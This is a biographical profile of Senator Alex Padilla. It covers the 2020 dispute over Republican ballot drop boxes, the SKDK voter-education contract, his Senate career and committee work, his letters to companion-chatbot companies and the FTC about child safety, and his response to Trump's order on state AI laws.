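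California lets voters choose someone else to return their ballots, a practice Republicans had often attacked as "ballot harvesting". Now the party said its drop boxes were a form of the same practice. Padilla answered that the person returning a ballot had to sign the envelope and give their name and relationship to the voter, which nobody does when a ballot goes into an unattended box. But the party's lawyer, Tom Hiltachk, relied on a provision in the same law that bars officials from rejecting a ballot just because those details are missing. He told reporters that an "overzealous volunteer" had put the "official" labels on only a handful of boxes, according to Michigan Public's *California Eases Off Legal Threats Over GOP Unauthorized Ballot Drop Boxes* (2020).

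By October 16 the two sides had reached a partial settlement, though they described it differently. The party agreed not to leave boxes outdoors or unattended or to present them as official. It kept collecting ballots in boxes watched by staff or volunteers, and its spokesman said it had conceded nothing. In the California Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Alex Padilla Statement on Unofficial Ballot Drop Boxes* (2020), Padilla accused the party of "saying one thing in the press and another through their attorneys".

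Becerra also demanded the location of each box and the names and contact details of the voters who had used them. On October 21 a Sacramento judge, David Brown, declined to order the party to hand over this information at once, finding no immediate harm to voters or the state, Courthouse News reported. Becerra dropped the case after the election. His office said it had been able to make sure the ballots were counted, while the party called the whole thing a political ploy, according to CBS News' *California Attorney General Drops Lawsuit Against State Republican Party*.

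Padilla and Becerra got what mattered most before election day, an end to unattended boxes that looked official. Their demand for voters' names was harder to defend. It had a narrower purpose than Kobach's request, but Padilla's public support for the subpoenas was odd after his stand on voter privacy in 2017. In 2021 the legislature banned ballot containers intended to deceive voters and said that the word "official" on a box could be evidence of that intent.

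### The SKDK contract

Padilla's office also had to explain the new voting procedures to the public. On July 17, 2020, it invited 15 political consultants and public affairs professionals to propose an advertising campaign called Vote Safe California. Seven firms replied, and on August 13 the office gave the $35 million contract to SKDKnickerbocker, now called SKDK. The firm was working for Joe Biden's presidential campaign and described itself on its website as "proud to be a part of Team Biden".

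There was some competition for this contract, but only by invitation, and people usually call it a no-bid contract. Padilla's office skipped the state's normal bidding rules because he had declared an emergency. CalMatters (2020) obtained hundreds of documents and emails about what followed. Mercury Public Affairs, one of the losing finalists, complained that SKDK had evaded a 15-page limit by linking to extra material, which brought its proposal to 49 pages. Mercury said the office had told it not to do this. Padilla's office replied that the usual procedures did not apply to an emergency contract. Fabian Núñez, a former Democratic speaker of the Assembly, made Mercury's complaint, so Republicans were not the only ones who objected.

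State Controller Betty Yee, another Democrat, refused to pay for the campaign. Padilla wanted to use money the budget had set aside for counties. He argued that a law signed in August required him to run a statewide campaign, that his office had spent county funds this way before, and that one campaign was more efficient than 58 county campaigns. Newsom's finance department agreed with him. Yee's staff answered that under the budget the money "shall be provided to the counties" and that only a handful of counties had agreed to let him use it. Padilla appealed to Yee personally on October 20, and her office refused again two days later. By then the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, an anti-tax group, had sued him. The campaign went ahead, and by November 2 the unpaid invoices came to more than $34.2 million.

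SKDK said the campaign was nonpartisan, and critics objected mostly to the firm's clients and how it had won the work, rather than to the content of the advertisements. Padilla later said he had not personally helped choose the firm, according to *'And Now, The Rest of the Story'*, a critical account from the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank. But he had signed the letter justifying the emergency, and a secretary of state should have seen the problem with hiring one presidential candidate's consultants to teach people how to vote.

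On December 23, the day after Newsom chose Padilla for the US Senate, both men promised that the state would pay SKDK. In February 2021 the California Legislature passed AB 85, which moved $23 million in state money and $12 million in federal money to the secretary of state's budget for voter education. The Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association (2021) complained that lawmakers had "retroactively slipped money into the right place". The new law allowed the state to pay SKDK, but it also suggests that Yee had read the original budget correctly.

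Padilla left the secretary of state's office in 2021. His six years there helped prepare him for his later post on the US Senate's Rules Committee, which handles federal election law.

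## In the US Senate since 2021: appointment, election, committees and technology policy

### The appointment

On December 22, 2020, Governor Newsom chose Padilla, an old friend, to serve the remaining two years of Kamala Harris's Senate term after she was elected vice president. The Independent's *California's 1st Latino US senator brings cheers, anger* (2020) reported that Padilla had run Newsom's short-lived 2009 campaign for governor and supported him early in the 2018 race. Padilla said their relationship was "absolutely" a factor.

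The Congressional Hispanic Caucus, a group of Latino Democrats in Congress, had backed Padilla for the seat, according to The 19th (2020). Latinos made up about 40% of California's population, but the state had never had a Latino senator in its 170 years.

Many Black leaders had spent weeks urging Newsom to pick a Black woman, suggesting candidates such as Representatives Karen Bass and Barbara Lee. Harris was the only Black woman in the Senate. London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, called the decision "a real blow to the African American community." About six hours after announcing Padilla's appointment, Newsom said he would nominate Shirley Weber, who is Black, to take over as secretary of state. Kerman Maddox, a Black Democratic consultant and fundraiser, said the nomination made him angrier because Newsom was treating the lesser job as compensation.

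Their complaint was with Newsom more than with Padilla, and Newsom seems to have accepted some of it. In March 2021 he promised to appoint a Black woman if California's other Senate seat opened up, and he appointed Laphonza Butler after Dianne Feinstein died in 2023. Feinstein's death also made Padilla the state's senior senator. Republicans objected to Padilla for a different reason, the $35 million SKDK contract, which the state still hadn't paid.

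On January 18, 2021, Harris resigned from the Senate, Padilla resigned as secretary of state, and Newsom made Padilla's appointment official, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom Formally Appoints Alex Padilla to the U.S. Senate* (2021). Harris swore Padilla in two days later, in her first hours as vice president.

### Two Senate contests on one ballot

In November 2022 Padilla ran in two elections for his Senate seat on the same day. One was for roughly the last eight weeks of Harris's old term, which ended on January 3, 2023, and the other was for the six-year term that followed. The first was needed because the US Constitution lets a governor fill an empty Senate seat only until voters can choose someone, and California changed its law in 2021 so that an appointee serves only until the next statewide general election.

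Mark Meuser, the Republican whom Padilla had beaten for secretary of state in 2018, was his opponent in both:

| Contest, November 2022 | Padilla | Meuser |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder of Harris's term | 60.89% | 39.11% |
| Full term, January 2023 to January 2029 | 61.06% | 38.94% |

No prominent Democrat challenged Padilla in 2022, although reporters had expected some to when Newsom appointed him. His share of the vote was a few points lower than in 2018, but California hasn't elected a Republican senator since 1988 and the result was never in much doubt.

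### What his committees let him do

Senators do most of their detailed work in committees, which hold hearings, question officials and rewrite bills before the full Senate votes. Padilla's office's *Committee Assignments* lists him on five committees for 2025 and 2026: Judiciary, Rules, Energy and Natural Resources, Environment and Public Works, and Budget. Republicans controlled the Senate in those years, so they chaired all the committees and decided which bills to take up.

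The Judiciary Committee handles civil rights, copyright, immigration and the confirmation of federal judges. Padilla also sits on its Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, which has questioned several AI executives. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Padilla is an ordinary member of the subcommittee. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota was its top Democrat in 2026, according to *Committee Musical Chairs* (2026), a forecast of Senate committee leadership.

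Padilla has more influence over immigration. He was the first Latino to chair the Judiciary Committee's immigration subcommittee, and he became its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, when Democrats lost the Senate. His first bill as a senator offered a path to citizenship for unauthorized immigrants doing essential work during the pandemic. The subcommittee also deals with visas for foreign engineers and researchers, a major concern for technology companies.

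His most senior committee post is ranking member of the Committee on Rules and Administration (the Rules Committee), which he has held since January 2025. The committee oversees the running of the Capitol, and its work on election law now includes fake recordings of candidates. In May 2024, when Democrats had the majority, it approved three bills on AI in elections. The first would have banned people from knowingly spreading deceptive AI-generated audio or video of federal candidates to influence an election, with exceptions for news and satire. The second would have required a notice on political advertisements made largely with AI, and the third would have told a federal agency to write advice on AI for election officials. Opponents of the first two argued that they would restrict legitimate political speech. None of the three became law in that Congress.

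With Democrats in the minority, Padilla has spent much of his time on the Rules Committee resisting the Trump administration. In September 2026 he and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, led all Senate Democrats in a brief asking the Supreme Court to block a Postal Service rule limiting mail-in voting. A lower court had already stopped the rule, and the Justice Department was challenging that decision. *Padilla, Schumer Lead All Senate Democrats to Urge Supreme Court* (2026), from Padilla's office, reports that 261 current and former members of Congress backed the brief. As ranking member, Padilla can't make the committee hold a hearing on the rule.

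The Energy and Natural Resources Committee is the closest match to the committee Padilla chaired in the State Senate. It oversees the Energy Department, which funds a large share of US physics and computing research, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates long-distance power lines and wholesale electricity sales. California can require its utilities to install smart meters, as it did while Padilla was in Sacramento, but it can't set the rules for a power line that crosses several states. The committee has become more important to AI companies as they build data centers that need as much power as a city.

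The Environment and Public Works Committee covers air pollution, water and highways. Its main technology dispute during Padilla's time has been over electric cars. The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter vehicle standards than the federal government if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver. In May 2025 Senate Republicans voted to cancel three of these waivers, including one for a rule to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. They said the rule would raise prices and that California was in effect making policy for the whole country, since other states had copied the rule.

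Republicans used a law that lets Congress cancel recent federal rules by a simple majority. The Senate's parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had advised that the law did not apply to waivers. Padilla made the same argument, and he had the better case on procedure. He said he would hold up four nominees to the EPA in protest, but a hold only slows a nomination, and Congress canceled the waivers anyway.

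Padilla has had more success working with Republicans on wildfires. In April 2025 he and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, introduced the Senate version of the Fix Our Forests Act. Among other things, the bill proposed a national center to combine data on weather, vegetation and fires and provide forecasts to firefighters. The proposal resembles his earthquake-warning law, which was also meant to get several agencies to share one technical system. Environmental groups opposed the bill because it would weaken reviews of logging and other forest projects.

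He also serves on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to advise it on uses of biology in medicine, farming, manufacturing and defense. In April 2025 the commission warned that the United States was losing its lead to China. It recommended spending at least $15 billion over five years and creating a White House office to coordinate the work. Padilla also belongs to the Senate's National Security Working Group, which doesn't write laws. Its members follow and can observe arms-control negotiations so that senators know what is in a treaty before they vote on it.

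Padilla's most consequential act on technology in Washington was probably his vote for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $52 billion for making and researching computer chips in the United States. Most of his party also voted for it, and it passed the Senate with 64 votes, so his was not decisive.

### Letters about chatbots

Padilla helped found the Senate Mental Health Caucus in 2023, and his first notable letters about AI also came out of his interest in mental health. In April 2025 he and Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, wrote to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai and Replika. All three make companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or fictional character in a continuing conversation. Megan Garcia of Florida had sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with one of its chatbots, died by suicide.

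A companion chatbot is always available, usually agrees with the user and can send voice messages and pictures of itself. The senators wrote that this leads people to become attached to the chatbot and trust it with details of their mental health, including thoughts of suicide, which it is "wholly unqualified to discuss." The Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Welch, Padilla Probe AI Chatbot Apps on Safeguards for Children* (2025) acknowledged that Character.AI and Chai had recently added safety features, but said it was unclear how reliable they were.

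The letter to Chai, published by the Office of Senator Alex Padilla (2025), asked for four things:

- every safety measure the company had used, with dates and any evidence on whether it worked
- a description of the training data, and how it affected the chance of a user meeting sexual or other sensitive material
- who made decisions about safety, how many people worked on it and when the company had hired them
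- what the company did for the mental health of staff and contractors who had to read disturbing material

These were good questions. A company can announce a parental control in a day, but the control is weak evidence of safety unless parents turn it on and it works. The hiring dates requested in the letters would also have shown whether a company had taken safety seriously before the lawsuits or only after them. But the letters proposed no rules, and the companies did not have to answer.

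Character.AI's head of communications, Chelsea Harrison, told KQED that the company had been in contact with both senators' offices. She pointed to a separate version of the service for teenagers and a summary of their activity that parents could see, but gave no figures on how well either worked. KQED's *AI Companions Can Be a Seductive Risk for Teens* reported no reply from Chai or Replika. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. By then it faced several lawsuits and a federal inquiry, so the letters were at most a small part of the reason.

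Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, praised the senators for drawing attention to the problem but thought bills in Sacramento had a better chance of becoming law. One of those bills, SB 243, became California's companion chatbot law that October. Its author was Steve Padilla, a state senator from San Diego who is not related to Alex Padilla.

Also in October 2025, Padilla and Adam Schiff, California's other senator, wrote to Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC, which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, had just begun reviewing chatbots. The senators cited Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County who killed himself after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His parents have sued OpenAI, which denies that it caused his death.

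The letter listed seven things for the review to cover (Office of Senator Schiff, 2025). It asked the FTC to check whether companies had tested their methods for spotting a child in crisis, whether parental controls were good enough, and whether companies marketed chatbots to children as companions. It also raised sexual exploitation and designs that keep young people talking. The letter also called for companies to have to report failures of their safeguards and for penalties for those that failed to protect children.

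Those two demands did not fit the FTC's review very well, because the commission was using a power to collect information from companies for a study and would have needed a new rule or a legal case to punish anyone. The senators' most original request, which did suit the review, was for companies to count the heavy users, especially teenagers, whom their own systems had flagged for self-harm and who then suddenly stopped using the service. Some of those users may have died, though others may just have deleted the app or switched to another. The count couldn't measure deaths, but it would give investigators a starting point, and only the companies have the data.

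The senators asked for a briefing by October 31, which fell during a federal government shutdown. The FTC is not known to have answered publicly.

A letter from two senators in the minority has little force. Even the chair of the Judiciary Committee generally needs the ranking member's agreement or a vote to subpoena documents, according to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*.

### Trump's order on state AI laws

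In 2025 the Trump administration and some Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July the Senate voted 99–1, with Padilla in the majority, to remove a proposed ten-year limit on state AI laws from a large budget bill. On December 11 Trump issued an executive order with the same aim, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14365, Federal Register, 2025).

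The order argued mainly that 50 different sets of rules are hard to follow, particularly for start-ups, which can't afford as many lawyers as large companies. It also argued that some state laws push companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate business outside the state's borders. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. It also called for a proposal for a federal law that would override state AI laws (known as preemption) but leave some areas, such as child safety, to the states.

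Padilla responded the same day in *Padilla Statement on Trump’s Executive Order Undermining California’s AI Leadership*, saying the administration was attacking "state leadership and basic safeguards in one fell swoop." He pointed out that California had both the leading AI industry and some of the country's strongest consumer protections. He wanted the government to strengthen federal agencies, invest in research universities and train or admit more skilled workers.

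California's success is decent evidence that regulation hasn't driven the industry away, although most of its AI rules were too new in 2025 to have had much effect. The statement went too far in saying the order tried to block or undo "all state regulation" of AI, because the order made an exception for child safety. An executive order also can't cancel a state law by itself. Padilla did not address the argument about 50 sets of rules, the strongest one for a national standard. Supporters of his own SB 1161 had used it in 2012 to keep state regulators away from internet phone service.

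The two positions can be reconciled. SB 1161 was a decision by California's legislature about California's regulators, and it left general consumer-protection law in place. With SB 1298, his driverless-car law, the state also acted before the federal government did. Padilla could reasonably accept a national AI law with strong protections and still oppose an order that attacked state rules before Congress had agreed on a replacement. He didn't say in the statement whether he would accept such a law.

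### The Noem press conference and the new majority

Padilla became much better known on June 12, 2025, when federal agents forced him out of a press conference in Los Angeles where Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem was speaking about immigration raids and the protests against them. Padilla said he was in the building for a military briefing and that an FBI agent and a National Guard member had escorted him to the room. He said he wanted to ask Noem a question because her department had not answered his earlier ones. The department said he had lunged toward Noem without identifying himself or wearing his Senate security pin, and that agents thought he was an attacker. Video shows him giving his name and title as agents push him back. The agents put him on the hallway floor and handcuffed him, then released him without charge. Noem met with him afterward for about 15 minutes.

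He considered running for governor in 2026 but announced in November 2025 that he would stay in the Senate. A year later Democrats won the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. On December 3, 2026, Schumer named Padilla chief deputy whip. A chief deputy helps the whip, Brian Schatz of Hawaii, find out how Democrats plan to vote and persuade the doubtful ones. The Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026) lists the post among more than a dozen leadership jobs. Schumer had just kept his own job as leader by beating Chris Van Hollen of Maryland 38–12, according to Stanton's *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (2026).

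With 56 seats, Democrats can confirm or reject Trump's nominees without Republican help. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so an AI bill would normally need at least four Republican votes and then Trump's signature.

Padilla is the obvious candidate to chair the Rules Committee, but his party had not confirmed him as of early December. The majority party usually picks its most senior available member on the committee. *Committee Musical Chairs* had predicted in July that he would stay the top Democrat on Rules, though it assumed Republicans would keep the Senate. Schumer's announcement did not cover committees. K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) predicted that members would settle many of these posts informally before the new Congress makes them official in January. As chair, Padilla could schedule hearings on mail voting and bring back the bills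 on deceptive AI in campaigns.
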